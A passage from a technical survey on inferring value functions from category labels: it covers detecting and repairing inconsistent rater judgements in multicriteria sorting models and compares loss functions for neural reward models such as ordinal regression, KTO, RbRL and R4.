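Errors in the rankings reduced accuracy only moderately. In the noisiest condition, where about a fifth of the comparisons implied by the rankings were reversed, the most probable function ordered 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 87% for a perfectly consistent rater. These figures are averages over one to ten sessions.

### Differences that change no decision

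Two different value functions can give every item the same label. Doubling all the contributions and both thresholds turns a value of 6 between thresholds of 5.8 and 6.3 into a value of 12 between 11.6 and 12.6, which changes no label. Shifting all the values and thresholds by the same amount changes no label either. Li and colleagues use both operations. They leave the scale open while they solve for the functions, because the lowest point of a curve that can fall as well as rise isn't known in advance. Afterwards they subtract each criterion's lowest contribution, subtract the sum of those lowest contributions from the thresholds, and divide everything by the same number, which leaves every item in its category. Rescaling the values but not the thresholds would move items into other categories.

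Other differences don't affect decisions about the current items but could affect decisions about new ones. Grillo and Zappalà illustrate this with 21 Italian regional health systems, each scored from 0 to 100 on prevention, primary care and hospital care. When the fitted curves have three segments, the first segment, from 0 to 33, adds the same amount to every region because no region scores below 35 on any measure. That amount is determined entirely by the prior and has no effect on the ranking. It would start to matter if a region with a score of 20 were added.

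In the same example, the weights are vague but the main verdict is firm, the reverse of the answer (6, 6). After three sessions with straight-line functions, the 90% interval for the weight of prevention runs from 0.11 to 0.88. Yet Veneto beats every other region with a probability of at least 91.5%, because it does well on all three criteria. Between Emilia-Romagna and Trento, Emilia-Romagna is ahead with a probability of 56.5%, but when the functions are allowed to bend, Trento is ahead with 63.6%. The choice between straight and curved functions therefore matters more for that pair than any of the rater's answers.

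A bank with a fixed batch of applications can check directly which uncertainties affect its decisions. This is harder for a reward model, because the system it is used to train will produce answers that didn't exist when the labels were collected.

### Choosing the next item to label

If the rater has time to label one more answer, (4, 9) is a better choice than (10, 1) or (6, 6). It has two possible categories. The label "acceptable" would remove 64% of the compatible set, and "bad" would remove 36%. Labeling (10, 1) would remove nothing, because "good" is the only label consistent with the others. The answer (6, 6) has three possible categories, but 90% of the compatible set puts it in "acceptable", so that label would remove only 10% of the set.

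*Active learning strategies for interactive elicitation of assignment examples* (Kadziński and Ciomek, 2021) compares two approaches to choosing which item a rater should categorize next. The simpler approach picks the item whose category is most ambiguous. The other estimates how much labeling each candidate would reduce uncertainty about all the items. Judged by how many questions a rater had to answer before the classification was sufficiently robust, the simpler strategies were competitive, and the others took significantly more time. Li and colleagues also ask about the most uncertain item. Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani generate examples one by one to narrow down the weights in a model with reference profiles (*A regret-based preference elicitation approach for sorting with multicriteria reference profiles*).

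Picking the best question for the next round can still be short-sighted, because two questions may be more useful together than either is alone. Wang and colleagues therefore plan several rounds ahead, using pairwise comparisons instead of category labels. They define the worth of asking about items $a$ and $b$ as the expected fall in the variance of the posterior:

$$v(a,b) = p_{ab}\,(V - V_{ab}) + p_{ba}\,(V - V_{ba})$$

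Here $V$ is the current variance, $p_{ab}$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers $a$, and $V_{ab}$ is the variance after that answer. The terms with $ba$ are the same quantities for the opposite answer. For category labels, the sum would have one term per category.

The number of possible question sequences grows too quickly to check them all, so the method uses Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. It simulates complete sequences of questions and answers, running more simulations for first questions that have done well so far, and then asks the first question with the best average result. After the rater answers, it plans again, taking the answer into account.

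In tests with 6 to 10 items and 2 to 5 criteria, this method left less uncertainty on average than six other strategies, and its advantage generally grew over eight rounds. Random questions did worst. However, all three measures in this comparison are measures of remaining uncertainty calculated from the method's own posterior, and one is the variance that the method tries to minimise. A posterior can be narrow but centred on the wrong function, so the results are good evidence that planning saves questions but weaker evidence that it finds the rater's true preferences.

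Grillo and Zappalà's method has no rule for choosing items, and their simulations drew items at random. The average probability the method gave to an item's true rank still rose from 0.145 after one session to 0.190 after three and 0.288 after ten. Sessions with more items yield more comparisons but also more mistakes, because neighbouring items are closer in value. For an inconsistent rater, Grillo and Zappalà recommend more sessions with fewer items in each. They leave selecting informative questions and testing the method with real people to future work.

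## When do one rater's labels contradict each other, and which label is at fault?

When a new label contradicts the old ones, the minimum error in the UTADIS program rises above zero. This error shows that there is a conflict, but not which labels are involved or how to resolve it.

The rater who labelled A, B and C could encounter this in two different ways. In the table, $w$ is again the weight of accuracy, and D is a new answer, one point less accurate than the D of the earlier examples. For now, suppose the rater labels only one of D and E.

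| Answer | Accuracy | Courtesy | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | good | $2 + 7w$ |
| B | 5 | 8 | acceptable | $8 - 3w$ |
| C | 8 | 1 | bad | $1 + 7w$ |
| D | 3 | 9 | good | $9 - 6w$ |
| E | 9 | 3 | acceptable | $3 + 6w$ |

### Conflicts under every model and conflicts under one

E is as accurate as A and more courteous, yet the rater put it in a lower category. This is a dominance violation, so no model in which a higher score never makes an answer worse can reproduce both labels. Different weights or curved marginal functions can't resolve it, and MR-Sort fails too, because E meets every cut-off that A meets.

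An analyst can find such violations without fitting a model, by comparing each pair of items in different categories, one criterion at a time. A batch of 1,000 items has at most 499,500 such pairs, which a computer can check in seconds.

The check gets weaker as the number of criteria grows, because fewer pairs have a dominant item. If scores on different criteria are independent, one item dominates the other in half of all pairs with two criteria but in only one pair in 512 with ten. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, so with ten criteria only two or three could reveal a violation. Real criteria often correlate, which raises that number. Still, finding no violations with ten criteria is weak evidence that the rater was careful.

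D neither dominates another answer nor is dominated by one, so its label can contradict the others only under a particular model of value. If value is a weighted average, D can be in a higher category than B only if $9 - 6w > 8 - 3w$, which means $w < 1/3$. But A can be in a higher category than B only if $w > 0.6$, so no $w$ allows both.

Any two of these three labels can hold together. A and B are consistent at a weight of 0.65, B and D at 0.2, and A and D at any weight because they are in the same category. But the three cannot all hold at once, so they form a *minimal conflicting set*, which is a set of labels that conflict but become consistent if any one of them is dropped. C is not part of the conflict. An analyst who compared labels only two at a time would never find the conflict.

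Some conflicts lie between these two cases. For example, no additive function, linear or nonlinear, fits the journalist's rule for cars, even though the rule produces no dominance violations. More permissive models produce fewer contradictions, and the most permissive monotone model leaves only the dominance violations.

### Tracing a conflict to its source

With three answers, the source of the conflict is easy to see. For larger problems, *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (Kadziński, Badura and Figueira, 2019) eliminates the unknowns one at a time and records every step. Each step combines an inequality that bounds an unknown from below with one that bounds it from above.

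In the example, B's label requires the threshold for "good" to be above $8 - 3w$, and A's label requires it to be at most $2 + 7w$, so $w > 0.6$. In the same way, the labels of B and D give $w < 1/3$. Together these bounds imply $0.6 < 1/3$, which is false. The record of which labels produced each inequality traces the contradiction to the labels of A, B and D.

Kadziński and colleagues illustrate the method with a chief executive who ranks five candidates for a sales job. The judgements are comparisons rather than category labels, but they become inequalities of the same kind. Two of them turn out to be incompatible if the marginal functions are straight lines:

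- The executive considers candidates 6 and 9 equally good. They have the same international experience. Candidate 6 has more experience of sales management (35 points against 9), and candidate 9 has better human qualities (88 against 25). For the two to be equal, human qualities must have about two thirds of the weight of sales management.
- The executive prefers candidate 8 to candidate 14, who has far more experience of sales management (62 against 25) and more international experience. Candidate 8 is ahead only on human qualities, by 12 points to 0. For that to be enough, human qualities must have about five times the weight of sales management.

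Each judgement is reasonable by itself. In the example, the executive removes candidate 14 from the ranking, and the remaining judgements are then consistent, with a weight for sales management between 0.43 and 0.6.

With this method, the number of inequalities can grow very quickly as the number of unknowns increases. Discarding redundant inequalities along the way keeps their number manageable, but the method may then miss some conflicts.

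### Listing the possible repairs

A rater who learns that three labels conflict still has to decide how to resolve the conflict, and a list of every *minimal repair* helps. A minimal repair is a set of labels whose removal restores consistency, when removing only some of them would not. *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2003) gives two algorithms that produce this list.

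The first gives each constraint a variable that can only be 0 or 1, where 1 means that the constraint no longer applies. Adapted to UTADIS, with one variable $y_a$ for each label, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_a y_a \\
\text{subject to}\quad & U(a) + M y_a \ge t_{k-1} \\
& U(a) - M y_a \le t_k - \delta \\
& y_a \in \{0, 1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The other UTADIS constraints are unchanged. $M$ is large enough that both inequalities hold automatically when $y_a$ is 1. If all values and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, $M = 2$ is large enough.

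For A to D the minimum is 1, and the solver may return B. The analyst then adds the constraint $y_B \le 0$, which forbids that solution, and solves the program again. The solver now returns A, and after a similar constraint on A, it returns D. Once all three are forbidden, the program has no solution, because dropping C alone doesn't remove the contradiction, so the complete list is A, B and D.

| Label dropped | Weights for accuracy that fit the other three |
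|---|---|
| A | below 1/3 |
| B | below 8/13, or about 0.62 |
| D | between 0.6 and 0.7 |

If the rater withdraws A, courtesy must count more than twice as much as accuracy, but if the rater withdraws D, accuracy must count more than courtesy. An answer with accuracy 10 and courtesy 1 must be "good" if the rater withdraws D and can't be "good" if the rater withdraws A.

Now suppose the rater labels both D and E. This creates two minimal conflicting sets, one with A, B and D and one with A and E, and a repair must drop at least one label from each. It can drop A alone, B and E, or D and E. Once the program has found the repair that drops B and E, the constraint $y_B + y_E \le 1$ rules out that pair and every larger set that contains it, but still allows a repair to include either label without the other.

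Dropping A is the smallest repair, but it is wrong if the labels of D and E were both mistakes. Mousseau and colleagues also list larger repairs, up to a size the analyst chooses, because a rater may prefer to give up two unimportant judgements rather than one important one. In their numerical example, the newest of eight constraints makes the set inconsistent. The options are to drop that constraint, either of two pairs of older constraints, or a group of four.

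Their second algorithm needs only ordinary linear programming. It relies on the earlier labels being consistent, so dropping the latest label is always one possible repair. To find the others, it keeps the new label and measures how close that label can come to being satisfied while the old ones hold. With A, B and C in force, D comes closest to the threshold for "good" at a weight of 0.6, where it falls 0.8 points short. Only A's lower bound and B's upper bound prevent it from getting closer, so the algorithm tries removing each of these, and either removal restores consistency. It doesn't need to test C. If neither removal had worked, it would have tried removing pairs of constraints.

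Both algorithms find the same repairs, and both are fast enough to use while the rater is present. In an illustration with data adapted from banking, 39 firms have scores on seven criteria, and an imaginary rater sorts them by risk of failure into five categories, from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk). The rater has compared the importance of several criteria, put firm 1 in category 5 and put firm 28 in category 1. When the rater then puts firm 31 in category 2, the judgements become inconsistent. There are three possible repairs, and each changes only one judgement. The rater can withdraw the statement that the third criterion counts at least as much as the fourth, move firm 1 to a lower category, or move firm 31 to a higher one.

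The rater decides that firm 31 may be in category 2 or 3, which restores consistency. The model now puts firm 39 in category 4, and the rater wonders why it can't be in category 3. To find out, the analyst adds "firm 39 is in category 3" as if it were a label and lists the repairs for the resulting conflict. The rater could withdraw the new label, withdraw a statement about two criteria, or move firm 1 out of category 5. Firm 1 has now come up in two conflicts, which is a good reason to recheck its label but doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

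### Widening a label instead of deleting it

Deleting a label often discards more information than necessary. A rater who has doubts about calling D "good" may still be sure that it isn't "bad". If the rater changes the label to "acceptable or good", D must still have a higher value than C, and the weight for accuracy must be between 0.6 and 0.615. If the label were deleted, the weight could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7.

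Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006), in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, extend the algorithms in this direction. For each label, they include the weaker versions as separate constraints. For example, "at least good" comes with "at least acceptable", so when the program removes the stronger constraint, the weaker one still applies. The algorithms are otherwise the same, and the size of a repair is now the total number of category steps it adds to the labels.

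They also let the rater say how confident they are in each judgement, and use the answers to order the repairs. One procedure first searches for repairs that affect only the least certain labels, then includes labels from the next level of confidence, and so on. The other adds up penalties, which are higher for steps that affect more certain labels.

In their example, an imaginary rater labels 11 of 40 items, using five categories and three levels of confidence. The model is ELECTRE TRI with fixed boundary profiles. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira's 2004 working paper of the same title lists all 11 minimal repairs. The table compares three of them. A step on a label carries a penalty of 1 if the rater is "not so confident" about the label, 2 if "quite confident" and 3 if "absolutely confident".

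| Repair | Labels widened | Category steps | Affects the "absolutely confident" label? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | yes | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | no | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | no | 11 |

Repair 1 takes the fewest steps, but it ranks below the other two because it overrides the one judgement the rater was certain of. These penalties follow from the stated confidence levels. The paper's figures (11, 11 and 10) don't match those levels and would rank repair 5 first.

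The example also contains a label that is inconsistent by itself. The rater put item 30 in the lowest category, but the item meets the boundary for the third category on all seven criteria, so no choice of weights could produce that label. Ten of the eleven repairs widen the label by at least two categories. The other keeps the label only by setting the required majority above 100%, which would put every item in the lowest category. Here the fixed boundaries are as suspect as the rater, but the algorithms take the boundaries as given and can only propose changes to the judgements.

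### Which label was the mistake?

We can't tell from the scores and labels of A, B and D which of the three labels is the mistake. For each one, a consistent rater could have made only that error. A rater with a weight of 0.65 for accuracy, and thresholds at 5.8 and 6.3, would agree with the labels of A, B and C but consider D "bad". A rater with a weight of 0.2 could agree with every label except A's, and one with a weight of 0.5 could agree with every label except B's.

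An automatic rule has to choose anyway, and different rules choose differently:

| Rule | Result for the labels of A, B and D |
|---|---|
| Remove as few labels as possible | a three-way tie |
| Remove the newest label | D goes |
| Minimise the total error | the whole error is on B |
| Minimise the largest error | A, B and D have equal errors |

As with the earlier version of D, minimising the total error puts all of it on B. Ignoring the small margin, the weight is now 7/13 (about 0.54), and B is too high by 8/13 (about 0.62). Minimising the largest error gives the same weight but raises the threshold for "good" by 4/13, so each of the three labels is off by 4/13.

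Minimising the total error and then deleting the label with the largest error would remove B every time, even when D was the mistaken label.

More information from the rater can settle which label is at fault. The rater can look at the three answers again or label another one. Before the rater labeled D, asking about an answer with accuracy 10 and courtesy 1 was pointless, because only "good" was possible. Now the question is useful: if the rater says "good", withdrawing A alone can no longer restore consistency, and if the rater says "bad", withdrawing D alone can't. Asking the rater is practical for a few dozen labels, but with hundreds of thousands, analysts have to rely on statistical methods to decide which labels look suspicious.

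### When the model is at fault

The rater may look at A, B and D again and stand by all three labels. Mousseau and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is too rigid and that the analyst should change it, whereas a rater who had misjudged an answer would revise the label. This test is useful but imperfect, because a rater who is told that their labels are "inconsistent" may change correct labels to satisfy the software.

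We can easily find a different additive model that reproduces all four labels for A to D. It assumes that the rater calls an answer "good" if it is outstanding in at least one respect. Accuracy adds nothing up to a score of 8 and 0.4 between 8 and 9. Courtesy adds 0.02 per point up to 8 and another 0.44 between 8 and 9. The thresholds are 0.1 and 0.3.

| Answer | From accuracy | From courtesy | Value | Category |
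|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 | good |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | acceptable |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | bad |
| D | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | good |

No label needs to be removed, and the same is true of the chief executive's judgements about the sales job. Candidate 14 scored 0 for human qualities. If the first few points on that criterion add a lot of value and later points add less, the executive can prefer candidate 8 to candidate 14 and still consider candidates 6 and 9 equal. However, the curved function does not remove the dominance violation involving E, because it gives E a value of 0.46, which is higher than A's.

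But a curve can fit the labels even if the rater doesn't have it in mind. If D's label was a slip, fitting the curve to it carries the mistake over to every new answer. One check is to ask the rater about an answer with 8 on both criteria, which the curved function puts in "acceptable". If the rater agrees, removing B or D alone no longer makes the remaining labels fit a weighted average, and A is the only single label whose removal does. If the rater also stands by A, that is good evidence for the curve. If the rater says "good" instead, this curve is wrong, and the labels of A, B and D are again suspect.

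Even a dominance violation isn't necessarily a mistake, since the rater may have responded to a quality that neither score measures, such as tone. In that case the analyst needs to add a criterion for that quality.

### Keeping the contradiction

Analysts don't have to resolve every conflict. Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński developed the *dominance-based rough set approach*, which leaves contradictory labels in the data and separates the conclusions that remain certain from those the contradictions make doubtful. It assumes that higher scores never make an item worse, but it uses no weights or value function.

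An item belongs *certainly* to "category $k$ or better" if it has a label of at least $k$ and so does every item that dominates it. It belongs certainly to "category $k$ or worse" if it has a label of at most $k$ and so does every item it dominates. In the example with A, B, C and E, the results are:

- A is certainly at least "acceptable", because E, the only answer that dominates it, is "acceptable". It isn't certainly "good", because E isn't "good".
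- E is certainly at least "acceptable", since nothing dominates it. It isn't certainly "acceptable" or worse, because it dominates A, which is "good".
- B and C are in no dominance relation that contradicts their labels, so "acceptable" and "bad" are certain.

The contradiction therefore leaves open only whether A and E are "acceptable" or "good". Two of the four answers have consistent labels, so the *quality of approximation* is 0.5. The method derives rules such as "if accuracy is at least 9, the answer is at least acceptable" from the certain part of the data. It derives approximate rules from the doubtful part, for example that an answer with accuracy of at least 9 and courtesy of at most 3 is "acceptable" or "good".

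If D replaces E, the method finds no contradiction, because D neither dominates nor is dominated by any other answer. That is the right result if the rater really does reward one outstanding quality, but if D's label was a slip, the method misses it. The method also doesn't produce weights, so its rules don't show how much accuracy makes up for a loss of courtesy.

The strict version is also fragile in large datasets. If a rater accidentally labels one excellent answer "bad", the label of every "acceptable" or "good" answer that it dominates becomes doubtful. Later versions therefore allow a limited share of counterexamples, or estimate from the data how likely an answer with given scores is to belong to each category.

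### Checking the rater without a model

All the conflicts so far depend on the items' scores, but judgements can also contradict each other regardless of the scores. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei, 2026) distinguishes the two problems. It calls judgements *consistent* if they agree with each other, and *compatible* if a value function of the chosen form can reproduce them. By these definitions, the conflict among A, B and D is a lack of compatibility. So is the dominance violation, since a consistent rater can still prefer an item that is worse on every criterion.

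Their method uses ratios instead of category labels. An expert picks the best and worst items from a small set, then says on a scale from 1 to 9 how many times better the best item is than each of the others, and how many times better each of the others is than the worst. The items in the middle are thus judged from both ends. In a case study on the logistics of European countries, the expert chose Estonia as the best of five and Moldova as the worst:

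| | Hungary | Latvia | Greece | Moldova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia is better by a factor of | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Better than Moldova by a factor of | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose a rater says that Estonia's lead over Greece is bigger than its lead over Latvia. Latvia should then be better than Greece. But the same rater also says that Greece's lead over Moldova is bigger than Latvia's lead over Moldova, so Greece should be better than Latvia. We don't need a value function to see that these answers conflict.

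Brunelli and colleagues use one index for such reversals of order and another for the sizes of the ratios. If Estonia is 5 times as good as Greece and Greece is 4 times as good as Moldova, Estonia should be 20 times as good as Moldova, but the expert said 8 times. With $a_{Bi}$ for the ratio of the best item to item $i$, $a_{iW}$ for the ratio of item $i$ to the worst, and $a_{BW}$ for the ratio of the best to the worst, the second index is

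$$CR = \max_i \frac{\left| a_{Bi}\, a_{iW} - a_{BW} \right|}{a_{BW}^2 - a_{BW}}$$

Greece has the largest discrepancy, with $(20 - 8)/56 = 0.214$. That is below the tolerance of 0.284 for a problem of this size, so the answers would have passed on this index alone. The index for reversals identified Latvia and Greece. The expert acknowledged the conflict, looked at the ranges of answers that would reduce it, and changed both of Greece's ratios, from 5 to 4 and from 4 to 3. This left the two countries tied, removed the reversals, and lowered the second index to 0.125. With only one conflict and one expert, the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't show how often raters correct the right answer.

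After the revision, the best value function still couldn't reproduce the ratios exactly. Brunelli and colleagues don't treat this as the expert's failure, because compatibility also depends on how flexible the model is. When the expert gave ranges instead of exact ratios, straight-line functions couldn't reproduce them, but functions with one bend per criterion could. With two bends, the model became much more flexible, and for five countries no other country was necessarily better. Brunelli and colleagues warn that adding bends just to improve the fit leads to overfitting.

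They also choose the items for comparison so that none dominates another, because a preference for a dominant item reveals nothing about the weights. However, dominance violations can't show up in such a set, so an analyst who wants to catch slips would do well to include a few pairs in which one item dominates the other.

The consistency check works because the expert judged Hungary, Latvia and Greece twice each. If a rater gives each item only one category label, no comparable check is possible unless the rater labels some items again.

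## How is a neural reward model trained on category labels?

UTADIS and MR-Sort need a table of scores. A clip of a robot or a chatbot's answer doesn't come with one, so developers have a neural network compute the value directly from the clip or the text. They train it by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the labels. If the labels contradict each other, training still ends in some compromise, and the developer gets no list of conflicts. The loss determines how far one wrong label can move the scores. It also affects what the network learns. With some losses it learns where "acceptable" begins, and with others it learns only which items are better.

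### Ordinal regression

The threshold model needs only one change to serve as a loss. The rater still compares an item's score $s$ with the thresholds, but now with some random error. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the probability of a label in category $k$ or below is

$$P(\text{label} \le k) = \sigma(t_k - s)$$

Statisticians call this the *cumulative logit* model. The probability of exactly category $k$ is the difference between two neighbouring values:

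$$P(\text{label} = k) = \sigma(t_k - s) - \sigma(t_{k-1} - s)$$

The first term is one for the best category, and the second term is zero for the worst. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of its probability, and training adjusts the network and the thresholds together.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and the network gives an answer a score of 1.5. The table shows the effect each possible label would have.

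| Label | Probability | Loss | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.08 | 2.58 | −0.92 |
| acceptable | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.55 |
| good | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.38 |

The push is the rate at which the loss falls as the score rises, so a negative push lowers the score. Its magnitude never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of a mistaken label. If raters gave this answer the three labels in exactly the predicted proportions, the pushes would cancel out and the score would stay at 1.5, so some disagreement is consistent with the model.

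Training on a "good" label always raises the score, but by less as the score gets higher. Training on an "acceptable" label moves the score towards 0, the midpoint between the thresholds, where that label is most probable.

This assumes that the same thresholds and the same amount of error apply to every item. The assumption fails if a rater grows stricter during the afternoon, which shifts the thresholds, or if some items are unusually hard to judge, which increases the error.

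### Numerical grades and binary labels

A simpler method treats the label as a number $y$ and minimises the squared error:

$$L = (s - y)^2$$

HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset to which Wang and colleagues later added their graded comparisons, suits this method. It contains about ten thousand pairs of answers, and raters graded each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model has one output, or *regression head*, for each of these five attributes.

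With squared error, the gradient from a wrong label grows with the label's distance from the network's prediction. If the network predicts 3.5, a label of 0 produces a gradient seven times as large as a label of 3. Squared error also assumes equal steps between grades, which matters once the scores serve as rewards. A chatbot whose answers earn 4 half the time and 0 otherwise has the same average reward as one whose answers always earn 2, but a rater who considers a 0 unusable would probably not consider them equally good.

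With only two categories, the single threshold can be set at zero, and the probability of "good" is $\sigma(s)$. This is ordinary logistic regression.

KTO, a method that Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, uses good/bad labels to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It takes an answer's reward $r$ to be proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. In place of a threshold there is a reference point $z$, an estimate of the average reward of the model's own answers. Leaving out the weights that let good and bad labels count differently, the loss is

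$$L = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(r - z) & \text{if the label is "good"} \\ 1 - \sigma(z - r) & \text{if the label is "bad"} \end{cases}$$

KTO's loss has no logarithm around $\sigma$, so labels that strongly contradict the current model have almost no effect on training. Suppose an answer is labeled "good" but its reward is 5 below the reference point. The gradient raising the reward would have magnitude 0.99 in logistic regression, but in KTO it is only 0.007. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the model is wrong, the label does little to correct it.

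### RbRL: fixed proportions and a pull within each class

White and colleagues designed the loss in their method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), for robot clips. The network predicts a reward for each step of a clip. The clip's *return* is the sum of these rewards, usually with later steps counting slightly less. RbRL turns returns into class probabilities in three steps.

1. It rescales the returns so that the worst clip in the dataset has a return of 0 and the best has a return of 1.
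2. It sorts the clips by return and places the class boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put there. If five clips have returns of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and the rater called two clips "bad", two "acceptable" and one "good", the boundaries are 0.3 and 0.8.
3. It computes a probability for each class from the clip's distance to the boundaries. With $\tilde R$ for the rescaled return and $B_0 = 0, B_1, \dots, B_q = 1$ for the boundaries, the probability of class $i$ is

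$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_{i-1})(\tilde R - B_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_{j-1})(\tilde R - B_j)}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only if the return lies between the class's two boundaries, so the class containing the return gets the highest probability. The developer sets $k$ to reflect how noisy the labels are, with a larger $k$ for a more reliable rater. The loss is again *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the rater gave.

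For a given set of returns, the boundaries depend only on how many clips are in each class, so they don't move if a rater accidentally swaps the labels of a good clip and a bad one. The rescaling is less robust, because a single clip with an extreme return pushes the rescaled returns of all the other clips close together.

Under the formula, only the classes between the worst and the best are most probable when the return is in the middle of the class, so training pulls only their clips towards the middle. White and colleagues say that every class is most probable exactly in its middle. The squared return $\tilde R^2$ appears in every exponent and cancels out, which leaves the worst class most probable at a return of 0 and the best class most probable at 1. With three classes of equal width and $k = 30$, the probability of "bad" is 0.966 in the middle of its class but 0.999 at the bottom,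 while the probability of "acceptable" peaks at 0.93 in the middle.

In both cases, the loss pushes clips with the same label towards the same return. A rater may consider some "acceptable" clips much better than others, but the network lowers its loss by predicting similar returns for all of them. As *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* points out, the rater's true reward function may therefore fail to minimise the RbRL loss even if every label is correct. This objection also applies to ordinal regression, which draws "acceptable" items together too.

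Using more classes preserves more detail in the ratings but makes consistent labelling harder. White and colleagues tested two to eight classes on a simulated running robot, with one of the researchers as the rater. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, although they did only three runs for each number. With simulated ratings, more classes improved results on one walking task and worsened them on another. The researchers also note that classes of very unequal size can impair learning and that tired raters may become inconsistent, and they leave both problems unsolved.

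### R4: comparing ranks instead of boundaries

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, does away with boundaries. Its method, R4, draws one clip at random from each class, so the correct order of the drawn clips is known. The network predicts their returns, and R4 ranks the clips by return and compares each rank with the label. With classes and ranks both numbered from 1, the loss for a draw of $q$ clips is

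$$L = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \left(\text{rank}_i - \text{label}_i\right)^2$$

Suppose the "bad" clip has a predicted return of 3.2, the "acceptable" clip 1.0 and the "good" clip 4.5. Their ranks are 2, 1 and 3, and their labels are 1, 2 and 3, so the loss is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3$, or about 0.67. If the first two returns changed places, the loss would be zero.

Ordinary ranks don't work for training because they change only when two returns cross. Raising the "acceptable" clip's return slightly would leave the loss at 0.67, so there would be no gradient to train the network. R4 instead uses *soft ranks*, which can change gradually as two returns approach each other. Each training step averages the loss over 64 draws.

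R4 doesn't constrain how far apart the returns are once they are in the right order. Clips in the same class can keep different returns, and raters can add or merge classes during training. The drawback is that R4, like the Bradley–Terry model, has no threshold above which a return counts as good enough.

#### The completeness theorem

The paper proves that a reward function the network can represent minimises R4's loss if and only if it gives every clip a higher return than every clip with a lower label. The set of such functions is the neural counterpart of the compatible set, without the thresholds. The loss's solutions are therefore *complete*, meaning none is missing, and *minimal*, meaning there are no extra ones.

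The proof needs three assumptions:

- The rater has a fixed reward function and sorts the clips by it without any mistakes.
- The network can represent that function.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks.

A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by allowing each soft rank to differ from the true rank by up to about 0.45 with three classes and 0.29 with twelve. This matters in practice because soft ranks that always equalled the true ranks would again give the network no gradient to learn from.

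The assumption of no mistakes is harder to relax. If the labels contradict each other, the target set is empty. Suppose a robot can take either a long step or a short one, and the reward for a step depends only on the step. A rater who likes variety labels a clip of two long steps "bad", a clip of two short steps "bad", and a clip of a long step followed by a short one "good". The mixed clip's return is a weighted average of the other two returns, so it can't be higher than both. No reward function of this kind reproduces all three labels, so the theorem doesn't apply.

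Such clear contradictions are probably rare in real clips, because almost every step differs a little from every other and a large network can give each its own reward. This makes mistakes harder to spot. If a rater accidentally labels a good clip "bad", the network may still find a reward function that fits all the labels. The target set then isn't empty, but it excludes the rater's true reward function, and the loss can still fall to zero.

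An appendix examines what happens with noisy labels. For a clip with average label $\mu$, the expected squared error is

$$(\text{rank} - \mu)^2 + \text{variance of the label}$$

The variance doesn't depend on the network, so the best rank is the average label. Suppose a rater calls one clip "good" 60% of the time and "bad" 40% of the time. Its average label is 2.2, which is above the 2 of a clip that always gets "acceptable". If the proportions were reversed, the average would be 1.8 and R4 would learn the wrong order. The analysis leaves out the effect of noisy labels on which clips R4 draws together. It also relies on an average that nobody observes if each clip gets only one label. The network can approximate that average by treating similar clips alike, but a network that memorises individual clips will also learn the mistakes in their labels.

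#### R4 against RbRL

The researchers first compared the two losses on fixed sets of clips, with ratings simulated from the task's built-in reward. They then had eight people rate clips. Seven rated Reacher, in which a robot arm has to reach a target, and six rated Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The participants rated more than 100 clips per task, and the researchers trained the reward models on a random 100 from each person. The table shows the trained robots' average final score on the built-in reward, where higher is better.

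| Task | Ratings | R4 | RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | simulated | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | simulated | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 |
| Half Cheetah | simulated | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 |
| Reacher | human | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | human | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 is ahead in every row, but the simulated results are less certain than the paper suggests because each method had only five runs. The paper claims faster learning or higher final scores on all three simulated tasks with p-values below 0.03, but its p-values for Reacher are 0.040 for the final score and 0.053 for learning speed. On the pendulum, the final scores are close, though R4 learned much faster.

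In a further test on six tasks, the robots collected new clips during training. R4 learned significantly faster than RbRL on three of the tasks by the paper's corrected threshold, and there was no clear difference on the two tasks with a four-legged robot. R4 also used a different schedule for requesting ratings and a different way of choosing clips, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the loss.

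The human study is the stronger evidence because the ratings were much messier. Participants chose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar built-in rewards. The researchers see this as a sign that people value things the built-in reward leaves out. The participants could also have been inconsistent, and we can't tell which explanation is right from one rating per clip.

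The study was also easier than ordinary rating work in some ways. Participants could skip any clip they were unsure about, and the instructions specified which behaviour was better, for example that several hops in a row were better than one. The scores therefore measure how well each method turned these instructions into behaviour, rather than how well it captured participants' own values.

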